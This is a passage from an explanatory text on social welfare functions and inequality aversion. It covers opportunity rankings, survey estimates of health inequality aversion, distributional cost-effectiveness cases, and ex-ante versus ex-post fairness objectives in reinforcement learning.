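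Giving every group equal weight would violate this axiom. Suppose an evaluator takes the geometric mean of two groups' EDEs, 6 and 2, and gets 3.46. If we split the poorer group into two identical halves, the EDEs become 6, 2 and 2, and the result falls to 2.88. Fleurbaey and colleagues give groups equal weight in their formula, so it has this problem when groups differ in size.

Weighting groups by size doesn't keep the result the same when a group is split into parts with different prospects. In the example above, suppose we learn that half of the people with poor parents grew up in cities, where the chance of earning $2 was 60%, and half in the countryside, where it was 20%. Nobody's income has changed, but V at θ = 2 falls from 0.330 to 0.313. If we learned enough to predict every income exactly, it would fall to 0.235. The function can compare societies fairly only if analysts record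 the same circumstances in each, and someone has to decide which circumstances count as beyond people's control.

### Opportunity in the United States

Wienand and colleagues apply their function to Americans born between the 1940s and the 1980s, using survey data to compare people's family income in their thirties with their parents' income when they were growing up. The intergenerational elasticity of income, which measures how strongly the two are linked, rose from 0.20 for the 1940s cohort to 0.44 for the 1980s cohort. This means that people whose parents earned 10% more could expect to earn about 2% more themselves in the 1940s cohort and about 4.4% more in the 1980s cohort. The sharpest increase was between the 1950s cohort, at 0.26, and the 1960s cohort, at 0.38.

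Average log income was almost the same for the 1950s and 1960s cohorts. The 1960s cohort was slightly ahead, so it ranks higher at θ = 0. As θ rises, the greater mobility of the 1950s cohort counts for more, and that cohort overtakes the 1960s cohort before θ reaches 2. The 1940s cohort ranks first and the 1980s cohort last at every θ. Wienand and colleagues prove that a ranking that holds at every θ also holds for a wider class of functions, including Atkinson functions of expected utility when utilities are positive.

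When Wienand and colleagues allow for sampling error in these rankings, any of the five cohorts could hold any rank at θ = 0. At θ = 2, they can't tell the 1950s and 1960s cohorts apart, but at very high θ the 1950s cohort is clearly ahead. The rankings also depend on how they measure income. Adjusting for household size puts the 1970s cohort first at θ = 0 and the 1940s cohort fourth.

The swap in ranking between the 1950s and 1960s cohorts also depends on how people are grouped. The main analysis treats each level of parental income as a separate group and estimates each group's expected log income from a straight line. At high θ, this puts most of the weight on people whose parents had the lowest incomes, some close to zero. Dividing parents into five equal groups by income and using each group's average instead puts the 1950s cohort below the 1960s cohort at every θ.

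The choice of θ matters even more for comparisons between regions. Among the 50 largest commuting zones, which are local labour markets, Los Angeles ranks 39th at θ = 0 but 6th when only the poorest group counts. Bridgeport, Connecticut, falls from 7th to 24th. With θ between 0 and 2, the average zone could have between five and six different ranks. If θ can take any value, the range is almost 18 ranks, and every zone's rank varies.

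### Another meaning of "ex ante" and "ex post"

Researchers on equality of opportunity use "ex ante" and "ex post" differently from researchers on risk. They distinguish circumstances, which people can't control, from effort, for which they hold people responsible. An ex-ante evaluator compares the prospects of groups with different circumstances, while an ex-post evaluator compares people who made the same effort and objects if their results differ. Wienand and colleagues place their function on the ex-ante side because it compares whole groups and contains no measure of effort.

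The two approaches can conflict. Suppose there are four groups, and half of each group makes a low effort and half a high effort. The table gives their utilities, with arrows for the effects of a policy:

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4 → 3 | 18 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 16 → 17 |
| Group 3 | 8 | 12 → 11 |
| Group 4 | 6 → 7 | 10 |

Group 1 is better off than group 2 at both levels of effort, before and after the policy, and group 3 is likewise better off than group 4. In each pair, the policy takes from the group with better prospects and gives to the one with worse prospects. Average utility falls from 11 to 10.5 in group 1 and rises from 9 to 9.5 in group 2. It falls from 10 to 9.5 in group 3 and rises from 8 to 8.5 in group 4. An ex-ante evaluator therefore approves of the policy.

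An ex-post evaluator instead compares people within each column, who all made the same effort. Among people who made a low effort, the policy takes from those with 4 and gives to those with 6. Among people who made a high effort, it takes from those with 12 and gives to those with 16. Inequality increases in both columns, so this evaluator objects.

In Fleurbaey's climate example, too, the averages along the rows improve while inequality within each column grows. But its columns are possible states of the world, only one of which will occur, whereas here all eight utilities in the two columns belong to people living at the same time. No risk remains, so an evaluator who ignores groups and accepts Pigou-Dalton can look at the final distribution. This evaluator also rejects the policy, because it takes from worse-off people and gives to better-off ones.

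The ex-ante approach is easier to apply because it requires data only on people's circumstances and results, whereas the ex-post approach also requires a measure of effort. However, an ex-ante evaluator must decide how to treat differences within a group. In the most common version, which Fleurbaey and colleagues call utilitarian reward, the evaluator compares the groups' average incomes and ignores differences within each group, assuming that they reflect effort. If some of them reflect luck or unrecorded circumstances, the evaluator is treating unfair inequality as fair.

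## How much inequality aversion do people show, and does risk change it?

Health economists have tried to estimate ε and κ by asking members of the public to choose between policies that help a healthier and a less healthy group by different amounts. Most respondents would give up some total health for more equality, but how much is less certain, because changing one answer can double ε.

### From a choice to a parameter

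The simplest way to measure inequality aversion is to ask people what share of a small transfer from a richer person to a poorer one may be lost, or "leak", on the way. If a respondent accepts a leak of up to half when the two people have 20 and 10, the formulas for the largest acceptable leak give ε = 1 (Atkinson) or κ = 0.069 (exponential).

Most of the health surveys use a benefit trade-off instead. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, started from expected years of full health at birth, which are 74 for the richest fifth of the population and 62 for the poorest fifth. Respondents made seven choices between two programmes. Programme A always added 7 years for the richest fifth and 3 for the poorest fifth. Programme B always added 3 years for the richest fifth, but its gain for the poorest fifth fell from 8 years in the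 first choice to 2 in the last.

Take someone who picks B when it offers the poor 5 years or more, and A when B offers 4 or less. Robson and colleagues treat this person as indifferent at the midpoint, 4.5 years. With the poor group first, (65, 81) is then as good as (66.5, 77). To find ε, we solve

65^(1−ε) + 81^(1−ε) = 66.5^(1−ε) + 77^(1−ε).

A computer gives ε = 5.36. If we divide every term by the first one, the left side is 1 + 0.383 and the right side is 0.905 + 0.478, and both come to 1.383. For the exponential form, we solve

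exp(−65κ) + exp(−81κ) = exp(−66.5κ) + exp(−77κ),

which gives κ = 0.074. After the same division, both sides come to 1.306.

Both forms fit the answer because each has one parameter and there is only one equation to satisfy. A rank-weighted rule also fits if it gives the poor group 4/1.5 = 2.67 times the weight of the rich group, because moving from A to B takes 4 years from the rich group and gives the poor group 1.5.

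To tell the forms apart, we need a second question with a different starting point. Suppose both groups could expect 31 fewer years, and so started at 31 and 43, and the programmes stayed the same. An exponential evaluator with κ = 0.074 is still indifferent when B gives the poor 4.5 years, because only absolute differences matter in that form. For an Atkinson evaluator with ε = 5.36, the indifference point falls to about 3.7 years. If B offers 4 years, the exponential evaluator chooses A and the Atkinson evaluator chooses B.

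### Estimates from different countries

Two later surveys used the same seven pairs of gains. In *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, Slejko, Ricci and colleagues (2025) compared a better-off fifth of Americans, expecting 69 healthy years, with a worse-off fifth, expecting 59. In *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026) kept the English starting levels but first asked about groups identified only by their health.

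| | Answers used | Would give up total health for equality | Median ε | Weight on a small gain to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 244 | 82% | 10.95 | 6.95 |
| United States | 1,290 | 88% | 12.12 | 6.7 |
| Netherlands | 472 | 88% | 5.36 | 2.58 |

The median English ε is twice the median Dutch ε, but the two median respondents answered only one of the seven questions differently. When B offers the poor 4 years, the English respondent still chooses B and the Dutch respondent switches to A. The median American gave the same answers as the median English respondent, and the American ε is higher only because the American groups start at different levels.

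The English figure of 10.95 is also less precise than its 95% confidence interval, 10.95 to 10.95, suggests. The interval has no width because the median stayed in the same answer category whenever the researchers resampled their data. That category covers indifference points between 3 and 4 years. Someone indifferent at 4 years has an ε of 7.43, while someone indifferent at 3 cares only about the worst-off group, so their ε is infinite. The value of 10.95 comes from assuming 3.5 years, and assuming 3.1 would give about 19.

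Robson and colleagues list medians from other countries that range from 3.52 in Norway to 27.16 in Australia, with Japan at 13.9. The Australian survey of 3,105 people, reported in *Aversion to income, ethnic, and geographic related health inequality* (Boujaoude, Dalziel and colleagues, 2025), implies that a gain to the poorest fifth should count about five times as much as one to the richest fifth. A gain to Indigenous Australians should count about six times as much as one to non-Indigenous Australians, and a gain to people in rural and remote areas about four times as much as one to people in major cities. Boujaoude and colleagues caution that such results are more reliable as ordered categories than as exact parameters.

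These values of ε apply only to years of healthy life. A life expectancy of 74 is only 1.19 times one of 62, so it takes a large ε to produce a weight of 7. If we applied an ε of 10.95 to incomes, an extra dollar for one person would count about 90 billion times as much as an extra dollar for someone with ten times the income.

The surveys also describe groups by their averages. In a group with a life expectancy of 62, some people will die in infancy and others will live to 95. Respondents are therefore judging inequality in expected health between groups, and their answers don't measure their aversion to inequality in the health individuals end up having.

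### Answers that no function fits

When B offers the poor 3 years, they gain the same from either programme, but the rich gain 4 more years from A. Choosing B then violates the strong Pareto principle, which favours an option that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. When B offers the poor 2 years, both groups do better under A. In the English sample, 27% of respondents chose B in at least one of these cases or were indifferent when it offered 2 years, as did 14% of Dutch respondents and the median respondent in a Canadian survey. No Atkinson or exponential function can represent these preferences, however high its inequality aversion parameter.

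Some of them may have misunderstood the task. The Dutch survey tested whether respondents could read the graphs and understood the programmes. Among those who did badly on these checks, 19.8% always chose B and 18.3% always chose A, which favours the rich. Among those who did best, the shares were 4.9% and 1.1%. In England, Robson and colleagues showed people a video setting out different views before they answered. They suggest the video may explain why their median was well below the 28.9 from an earlier English study, which used face-to-face interviews and smaller steps.

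Some respondents also reject anonymity. The Dutch researchers repeated their questions with the groups labelled as the richest and poorest fifths. Of the respondents whose answers could be compared, about half answered as before, 31% gave up more total health when the worse-off group was poor, and 18% gave up less. Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, used a different experiment to separate aversion to health inequality itself from extra priority for the poor, and found that a larger share, 71.5%, were neutral between rich and poor. Representing the views of someone who gives extra priority to the poor as such requires separate weights for rich and poor as well as ε.

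### Testing the two forms

In *Inequality Aversion in Health*, Horn, Norheim and Barra (2025) tested the two forms in the way described above, giving 946 Norwegians two sets of trade-offs that started from different degrees of inequality. If a respondent's aversion is relative, both sets should give the same ε, and if it is absolute, both should give the same κ. Across all answers, the median ε was 3.52 and the median κ was 0.05, but individuals' parameters from the two sets did not match convincingly. They conclude that people's aversion may be neither constantly relative nor constantly absolute.

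This could mean that people's aversion changes with the level of health, as in the functions that Echenique and colleagues propose. It could also mean that people answer inconsistently. The questions offer only a few switching points, so one mistaken answer can move ε from 5 to 11.

A survey of the Chinese public, *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, asked how many people one programme would have to benefit to be as good as another with a different number of recipients and a different benefit for each. Respondents preferred to spread small benefits widely, but above about 4.6 years per person they preferred to give large benefits to fewer people. The second preference conflicts with an inequality-averse Atkinson or exponential function of total years, which always favours spreading a fixed number of years if everyone starts equally healthy, however large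 the benefits. Respondents may have been judging the size of each gain instead of the final distribution, perhaps because a few extra months seem trivial and ten extra years do not.

### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

People's own position can influence their answers. In the American survey, respondents from households with incomes of $100,000 or more were about one and a half categories less averse to inequality than those from households with incomes below $50,000. Among Dutch respondents whom the researchers classified as selfish, those who identified more with the worse-off group were more averse to inequality, but there was no such link among those classified as altruists.

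One way to remove this influence is to ask people to choose as if they had an equal chance of being in each group, as Harsanyi's observer does. We can convert their answers into ε with the same equations, but ε then measures how much risk people would accept for themselves. A purely selfish person who dislikes risk may choose an equal society.

Hansen, Kjær and Gyrd-Hansen (2025), in *The Citizens' Distributional Preferences for Health Care Resource Allocations*, compared two perspectives by randomly assigning some respondents to allocate treatment among other people and others to choose as if buying insurance for themselves. They call the first perspective ex post and the second ex ante. Their ex-ante perspective differs from the ex-ante rule for social welfare, which can include aversion to inequality between people's expected utilities.

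People choosing insurance gave less support to maximising total health and more to equality. Healthcare Economist's *Inequality aversion and option value* quotes the researchers' explanation that people value knowing a treatment will be available even if they are unlikely to need it. If so, a utilitarian can count this reassurance as part of people's utility, and the preference for equality behind the veil of ignorance gives no reason to stop adding up utilities.

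Rawls thought that people behind the veil of ignorance shouldn't know the probability of being in each position. In the experiment reported in *Preferences for equity in health behind a veil of ignorance*, participants chose how to divide life years between two groups. Some knew the probabilities and others did not, but both sets of participants favoured balanced distributions to the same degree. This is some evidence that withholding probabilities doesn't make people much more cautious, though it doesn't show whether the probabilities should be withheld.

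### Unequal losses and shared risks

Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2019), in *Comparing aversions to outcome inequality and social risk in health and income*, tested whether people treat inequality and shared risk alike. In 2012, interviewers in and around Madrid and Barcelona asked respondents to imagine a community of 1,000 people that was certain to lose two weeks of health each. The alternatives were:

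- Unequal loss: 500 people chosen at random lose four weeks each, and the others lose nothing.
- Shared risk: there is a 50% chance that all 1,000 people lose four weeks each, and a 50% chance that nobody loses anything.

The interviewers varied the four-week loss between three and six weeks to find the length at which each respondent was indifferent between it and the certain loss. They asked the same questions about lost income. The losses fell in different weeks, so the whole community was never ill or short of money at once.

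For income, respondents were more averse to the unequal loss than to the shared risk, but for health they were more averse to the shared risk. Both differences were statistically significant, whether Abásolo and Tsuchiya assumed relative or absolute aversion.

Each person has the same chances under the unequal loss as under the shared risk, so the two are equally good under the ex-ante and additive ex-post rules, however we convert weeks into utility. Expected EDE is higher under the shared risk. The answers about income therefore fit expected EDE, but the answers about health don't fit any of the three rules. People may see it as a catastrophe when everyone falls ill, and none of the three rules includes a separate penalty for catastrophes.

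Earlier experiments suggest the opposite for health and safety. Abásolo and Tsuchiya cite a 1988 study in which students preferred that miners trapped in two separate mines share the same fate. In a 2003 study, eight-year-olds allocating prizes also preferred a shared risk to an unequal result.

People also care about how chances are distributed. Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023), in *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, had students act as impartial spectators and choose between risks to other people's health. The students disliked unequal chances, and there was much weaker evidence that they favoured unequal outcomes. Expected EDE can't explain a dislike of unequal chances, because it assigns Diamond's coin toss no higher value than giving the prize to Ann.

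### Giving money or giving chances

Researchers have used experiments with real money to test whether people try to equalise chances or outcomes. Many of these experiments use the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to share with another, who has no say. *Dictating Risk* (Brock, Lange and Ozbay, 2013) compares the standard game with versions in which giving up money improved the recipient's chance of a prize or left the recipient with some other risky payoff.

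People who gave more in the standard game were also more likely to equalise chances, which someone who cares only about final payoffs has no reason to value in themselves. People generally gave less when the recipient faced a risk. When giving raised the chance of a prize, dictators gave up about 15% of their money on average, compared with 21% in the standard game. Someone who compares only expected payoffs should treat a 50% chance of $10 like $5 for certain. Brock and colleagues conclude that neither concern for final payoffs nor concern for expected payoffs can explain the behaviour on its own. They suggest combining the two, much as the average of the ex-ante value and expected EDE does.

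Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016), in *Dictating the Risk*, a comment on the experiment, dispute the case against a purely ex-ante explanation. They argue that results from the most relevant versions of the game did not differ significantly, and that the versions disclosed different information. They also object that the conclusion assumes people are risk-neutral. If a recipient's utility is the square root of money, $5 for certain is worth 2.24, but a 50% chance of $10 is worth only 1.58. A dictator who cares about expected utility might therefore give less when giving buys the recipient a chance of money instead of a certain amount, because each dollar does the recipient less good. Freundt and Lange (2017) also note that models of fair chances usually compare expected payoffs and can be extended in different ways to people who dislike risk.

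This dispute matters because social welfare functions apply to utilities. The experiment rejects an ex-ante rule for dollars, but it can reject an ex-ante rule for utilities only if we know how people's utility depends on money. The results are stronger evidence against a purely ex-post view, since the most generous people deliberately equalised chances.

### Fair beforehand and fair afterwards

People who care about fairness in both chances and outcomes may change their minds once they know who has won. In an experiment by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, the most common pattern was to choose the option that gave people fair chances before the uncertainty was resolved, then switch to the option with the fair outcome afterwards.

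An ex-ante evaluator who ignores past chances makes the same kind of reversal, which Gustafsson used as an objection to the ex-ante rule.

The participants may have reversed their choices because their preferences are inconsistent over time. In that case, those who foresee the change should want to commit to their first choice. Or they may follow a rule such as "choose whatever is fair now", in which case they have no reason to commit and can plan the switch in advance.

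Andreoni and colleagues tested these explanations by asking participants to plan for each possible result and offering them a chance to commit. People differed, but the most common attitude was a consistent preference for simple fairness rules. The ex-ante rule therefore has less support than participants' first choices suggest. Many people who choose a fair lottery apparently don't think equal chances justify an unequal result, but they don't seem to be ex-post evaluators either, who would judge the lottery by its outcomes from the start.

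### Should public attitudes decide the matter?

Public agencies have the strongest case for using surveys. Standard cost-effectiveness analysis in health counts every year of healthy life equally, which amounts to setting ε at zero. That is also a value judgment, and Robson and colleagues note that most respondents in every country surveyed reject it. An official who has to choose a value of ε can reasonably prefer one the public supports to one an analyst picked. Surveys also bear on the axioms. Economists often defend an axiom as intuitively compelling, which is harder to maintain if many people who understand it disagree.

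A critic can reply that the popularity of a moral view doesn't make it true. If most people thought that gains to an unpopular minority counted for less, few ethicists would change the weights to match. Surveys also don't test every part of a social welfare function. Researchers who use benefit trade-offs assume the Atkinson or exponential form and then estimate its parameter, so a median ε of 5.36 isn't evidence for the Atkinson form. The Norwegian study did test the forms, but it could only cast doubt on whether they describe people's answers. Someone who thinks that multiplying everyone's well-being by the same positive number shouldn't affect any comparison may decide that the respondents were mistaken.

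How much weight survey answers deserve depends partly on what the social welfare function is for. They are the main evidence if the function is meant to represent the public's values. If it is meant to rank distributions by how good they really are, survey answers are at most evidence about intuitions, and an argument can outweigh them.

Even an agency that wants to follow the public has to decide which answers to count. It could discard answers that violate the Pareto principle, but then it would be relying on an axiom that some of the public rejects. It could also discard answers from people who didn't understand the questions. The Dutch researchers excluded 629 of 1,101 respondents for this reason, and those excluded tended to be older, poorer and less educated than the rest. The researchers reweighted the remaining answers by age, sex and education, but this can't correct for other differences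 between the people they kept and those they excluded.

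## How does the choice of function change decisions in practice?

Health analysts apply these functions to years of healthy life, environmental policy analysts to cancer risks, and machine learning analysts to the rewards a program earns for its users. They also differ over whether to average over chance before or after applying the function. Some of these choices reverse decisions, while others barely affect them.

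### Screening reminders in England

Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis adds to the standard method by considering who gains health from a programme and who loses out when the money comes from other services. In *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2015) illustrate the method with England's bowel cancer screening programme, which posts test kits to people aged 60 to 74. Up to 73% of women in the least deprived areas return the kit, but as few as 38% of men in the most deprived areas do.

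The health service could send everyone a basic reminder for £3.50, which raises uptake by 6 percentage points. Or it could spend £7 per person on a letter signed by the recipient's own doctor, which raises uptake by 12 points, and send it only to deprived areas and areas where many residents come from the Indian subcontinent. Asaria and colleagues compare these options with screening without reminders and with no screening at all:

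1. They divide the population into 20 groups by sex, area deprivation and ethnic mix, and estimate each group's life expectancy at birth, adjusted for quality of life. It ranges from 60.2 years for men in the most deprived areas to 74.8 for women in the least deprived.
2. They simulate how the cancer develops and how many people in each group return the kit, which gives the health gain for each group.
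3. They subtract the health that the spending costs other patients, assuming that every £20,000 displaces one year of full health. Screening a million people without reminders costs £72 million over their lifetimes and so displaces 3,600 years, which they share equally across the population.
4. They remove any differences that the evaluator considers fair. For example, if the gap between the sexes is fair, women get the figure predicted for men from the same kind of area.
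5. They test whether one option wins under every inequality-averse function, and calculate EDEs if none does.

The universal reminder leaves no group worse off than screening without reminders or no screening, so the choice is between the universal and targeted reminders. The universal reminder adds about nine more hours of healthy life per person on average, or roughly 1,000 years across a million people. The targeted reminder does more for the least healthy, and it ranks higher under the Atkinson function when ε is above 8 and under the exponential function when κ is above 0.12.

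Robson and colleagues point out that the targeted reminder is the better choice at both of their English survey medians, ε = 10.95 and κ = 0.15. The universal reminder would be the better choice at the Dutch median of 5.36, so a difference of one survey answer is enough to change the decision.

The best option also depends on who loses health to pay for the programme:

| Who bears the cost | ε = 1 | ε = 7 | ε = 30 |
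|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | Universal | Universal | Targeted |
| The healthiest group (reminders only) | Universal | Targeted | Targeted |
| The least healthy group | Universal | No reminder | No screening |

If the least healthy group bears the costs, a strongly inequality-averse evaluator would prefer no screening, since most of the benefit goes to healthier people. The exponential form gives the same nine winners when κ is 0.025, 0.1 and 0.5, so the choice of form matters less here than the assumption about who bears the costs. Asaria and colleagues assume for convenience that the costs are shared equally, and have no evidence for this.

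The fairness judgment in step 4 can also determine which option is preferred. If an evaluator considers the health gap between deprived and other areas fair, the universal reminder wins at every value of ε and κ tested. Changing the judgments about sex and ethnicity makes no difference.

Asaria and colleagues measure inequality ex ante, after averaging over each person's luck, because a group's life expectancy already averages over who gets cancer and when. Someone who compared the lives people actually end up with would find far more inequality. If everyone expects 70 healthy years, but half get 50 and half get 90, the EDE at ε = 10.95 is only 53.6. An extra year for someone who gets 50 would count about 620 times as much as one for someone who gets 90, whereas the survey respondents' weight on the poorest fifth was only about seven. Preventing early deaths, wherever they occur, might then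 matter more than narrowing the gap between areas.

An analyst can treat uncertainty about the model differently from individual luck. *Efficiency and equity of community-based falls prevention pathways* runs its simulation many times with different assumptions and reports the average EDE across the runs. It therefore takes an ex ante approach to individual luck and an ex post approach to errors in the model.

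The falls study also shows the difficulty of borrowing parameters. It takes ε = 11 and κ = 0.15 from the English survey, which asked about whole lifetimes, and applies them to net health benefit, which is the health people get minus the health that the costs displace. For life expectancies of 74 and 62, the parameters imply similar weights on a gain to the worse-off group, 7.0 under the Atkinson form and 6.0 under the exponential form. But if an analyst applied them to older people with 12 and 10 healthy years left, the weights would be 7.4 under the Atkinson form and 1.35 under the exponential form.

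### Cancer risk from formaldehyde

Sheriff and Maguire (2020) apply the exponential EDE to a proposed US rule on formaldehyde from pressed wood, a common material in buildings and furniture. Congress had acted partly because of high formaldehyde levels in trailers that housed people after Hurricane Katrina. But the emissions fade with time, so concentrations are highest in new homes with new furniture, and richer people might have gained most from the rule.

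Sheriff and Maguire measure expected risk, not realized harm. For each person, a model estimates the probability of a fatal cancer from the home's age, type and ventilation and the person's own age. They then take the EDE of these probabilities for the whole population and for groups defined by race, ethnicity and income. This is again the ex-ante order. These are the results per million people, where lower is better:

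| | No rule | Proposed rule | No added formaldehyde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 1.217 | 1.183 | 1.081 |
| EDE, whole population | 1.352 | 1.294 | 1.141 |
| EDE, above the poverty line | 1.328 | 1.272 | 1.124 |
| EDE, below the poverty line | 1.500 | 1.427 | 1.246 |

The strictest standard is best for every group, whether κ is lower or higher. The proposed rule also helps people below the poverty line slightly more than people above it, so the worry about richer households was largely unfounded.

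The order of averaging affects what the analysis can detect more than κ does. Across 296 million people, the average risks imply about 360 fatal cancers without the rule, 350 with the proposed rule and 320 with the strictest standard. If the evaluation considers only whether each person gets a fatal cancer, the EDE depends only on the number of victims. Moving risk from poor people to rich people while keeping the expected number of cancers fixed would then make no difference under the additive ex-post rule and almost none under expected EDE, because small independent risks with the same total give nearly the same probability distribution for the number of deaths.

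An ex-post evaluator would care which group the victims come from only if utility included income or other parts of well-being. Sheriff and Maguire's measure also leaves these out. It compares people's risks as if everyone had the same income, so being poor does not give a person's risk extra weight.

The form and κ don't affect the choice of policy in this case, but using an income formula for a harm can reverse it. Sheriff and Maguire point out that several pollution studies used Atkinson's index without changing the sign of its parameter. Suppose two people face risks of 1 and 9 per million, and a policy would give each a risk of 4. The income formula at ε = 1 gives the unequal risks an EDE of 3. Since a lower risk is better and 3 is less than 4, an evaluator using this figure would reject the policy, even though it makes the risks lower on average and more equal. With the sign reversed,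 the EDE of the unequal risks is 6.4, and the policy is an improvement.

Reporting an inequality index without the EDE can also mislead. With no added formaldehyde, white people have the highest inequality index of the five racial and ethnic groups, but also the lowest EDE because their average risk is lowest.

### Two objectives in machine learning

In reinforcement learning, a program uses the rewards that follow its actions to learn which actions to take. If its actions affect several people, it can receive a separate reward for each person, and the sum of a person's rewards over a run is that person's return. Researchers who care about fairness apply a social welfare function to these returns. In the ex-post order, they calculate welfare for each possible run and maximize its expected value. In the ex-ante order, they calculate each person's expected return first and maximize the welfare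 of those expected returns.

With an ordinary sum of rewards, the program can choose each action based only on its current situation, because past rewards add the same amount to every option. With a non-linear function, the best action can also depend on past rewards. Suppose welfare is the product of two people's returns, the first step has given each person 1, and the program can now add (8, 0), (3, 3) or (0, 8). The totals would be (9, 1), (4, 4) or (1, 9), so the second action is best, with a product of 16. If the first step had given (2, 0) instead, the totals would be (10, 0), (5, 3) or (2, 8). Their products are 0, 15 and 16, so the third action would be best, even though the available actions are the same.

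For the ex-post objective, *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) adds the running totals to the program's description of its situation. It then rewards each action by how much it raises the welfare of those totals, and these increases add up to the welfare of the final returns.

Running totals don't solve the ex-ante problem. Starting from (1, 1), a program that tosses a coin to choose between the first and third actions gives each person an expected return of 5, so the product is 25. The value of the first action therefore depends on how often the program takes the third action in other runs. Kim and colleagues handle this by choosing the frequencies of all actions in all situations together. Expected returns are linear in these frequencies, so maximizing a concave welfare function is a standard convex optimization problem.

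One simulation compares the ex-post and ex-ante objectives for a taxi that serves two groups of passengers. The ex-post program serves both groups in every run. The ex-ante program serves only the first group in some runs and only the second in others. After three trips for the first group, the ex-post program switches to the second group, while the ex-ante program continues with the first.

Researchers disagree about which objective is fair. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses expected welfare and illustrates why with a program that gives 1 to one of two users at random and nothing to the other. The geometric mean of their expected returns is 0.5, but the geometric mean of their actual returns is zero in every run. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) choose the welfare of expected returns in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*,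 because they think expected welfare can't ensure fairness when the welfare function is non-linear.

Their reason is unconvincing. By Jensen's inequality, the welfare of expected returns is never lower than expected welfare, so a program that achieves high expected welfare also does well by the ex-ante standard. The example of the two users shows that the reverse isn't true. Siddique and colleagues also make their program keep track of past rewards, which Kim and colleagues find unnecessary when the welfare function applies only to expected returns.

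The argument for the ex-ante objective is stronger when the same people use a program many times. If the taxi serves the same passengers every day, each group's total over a year will be close to its expected daily return times the number of days. Judging expected returns for one day is then nearly the same as judging final outcomes for the year. This averaging doesn't help a passenger who needs the taxi only once.

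The strength of inequality aversion, ε, can also change what a program does. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study how many questions a chatbot should ask before guessing the rest of a user's preferences. They apply the additive ex-post rule to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Each question lowers a user's utility by 0.3, and each wrong guess lowers it by 1. Asking four questions is best at ε = 0 but serves people with unusual tastes badly. The best number rises to nine at ε = 5 and to all ten at ε = 10.

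Two papers prove how much harder it is to do well by the ex-post standard. In *Fair Prophets*, Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026) consider a planner who divides a budget among people who arrive one at a time. Each person's utility is their share multiplied by a value that the planner learns only when they arrive. A planner who knows the probabilities can always achieve at least half the ex-ante Atkinson welfare achievable with perfect foresight, whatever ε is. For expected EDE with ε above 1, the guarantee falls to 1/n with n people, or 1% with 100 people. People with low values need large shares to keep up with the others, and they may arrive after the planner has spent most of the budget.

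At ε = 1, the ex-post problem becomes easy. Equal shares are always best, because the geometric mean of people's utilities is the geometric mean of their shares times that of their values. These guarantees compare each planner with a better-informed planner who has the same objective, so they don't measure how far apart the two objectives' best policies are.

*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* proves a smaller gap between the two objectives when a facility is placed using addresses that people may misreport. On a line, a coin toss between the leftmost and rightmost addresses gives everyone an expected distance of half the length between them, the lowest possible value for the largest expected distance (the ex-ante objective). But someone at one end always has to travel the whole length, twice as far as if the facility were in the middle. Among rules that give nobody a reason to lie, the best achieves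 an expected largest distance (the ex-post objective) of 1.5 times the optimum. In two dimensions, one such rule gets within 1.598 times the optimum ex ante, but no such rule can do better than 1.605 times ex post. As the number of dimensions grows, neither objective allows a guarantee much better than twice the optimum.

### What analysts should report

In 2011, Maguire and Sheriff called for research on suitable values of κ, which they considered particularly important for making the exponential index useful to regulators. Without an agreed value, analysts can show how the best policy changes as aversion rises, and a few policies may be enough to cover the whole range. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) look for small sets of policies that include a nearly optimal one for every ε from zero to infinity. For an Indian health programme that decides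 which mothers receive calls from health workers, a single policy achieves at least 92% of the best available welfare at every ε they checked, and a set of two achieves 98%. In a simulation of disaster relief, one policy guarantees only 71%, but a set of four guarantees 99.8%. Officials can then compare how a few policies affect each group, which is easier than choosing ε in the abstract.

The cases above suggest a checklist for anyone who publishes such an analysis:

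- State the quantity and its unit, and whether more of it is good or bad, since describing a risk as a chance of survival can reverse a ranking. Give κ to enough digits. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* reports a median of 0.1, which is too coarse to show whether it lies above the 0.12 at which the English screening decision changes.
- Name the groups, say which gaps between them count as unfair, and say who bears the costs. In the US mobility data, sorting parents into fifths was enough to change which of two generations ranked higher.
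- Give the order of averaging separately for individual luck and for uncertainty about the model. If the order is ex post, say whether the analysis averages EDEs, as Dütting and colleagues do, or sums, as Park and colleagues do.
- Name the form. If the decision is close, show the other form too, with both parameters fitted to the same trade-off.
- Show results from zero aversion up to the highest value that someone might reasonably defend, and give the value at which the decision changes. *The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment* notes that earlier literature suggests an ε between 0.5 and 3 for the United States. An analysis of the English screening reminders that stopped at 3 would never show the targeted reminder winning.
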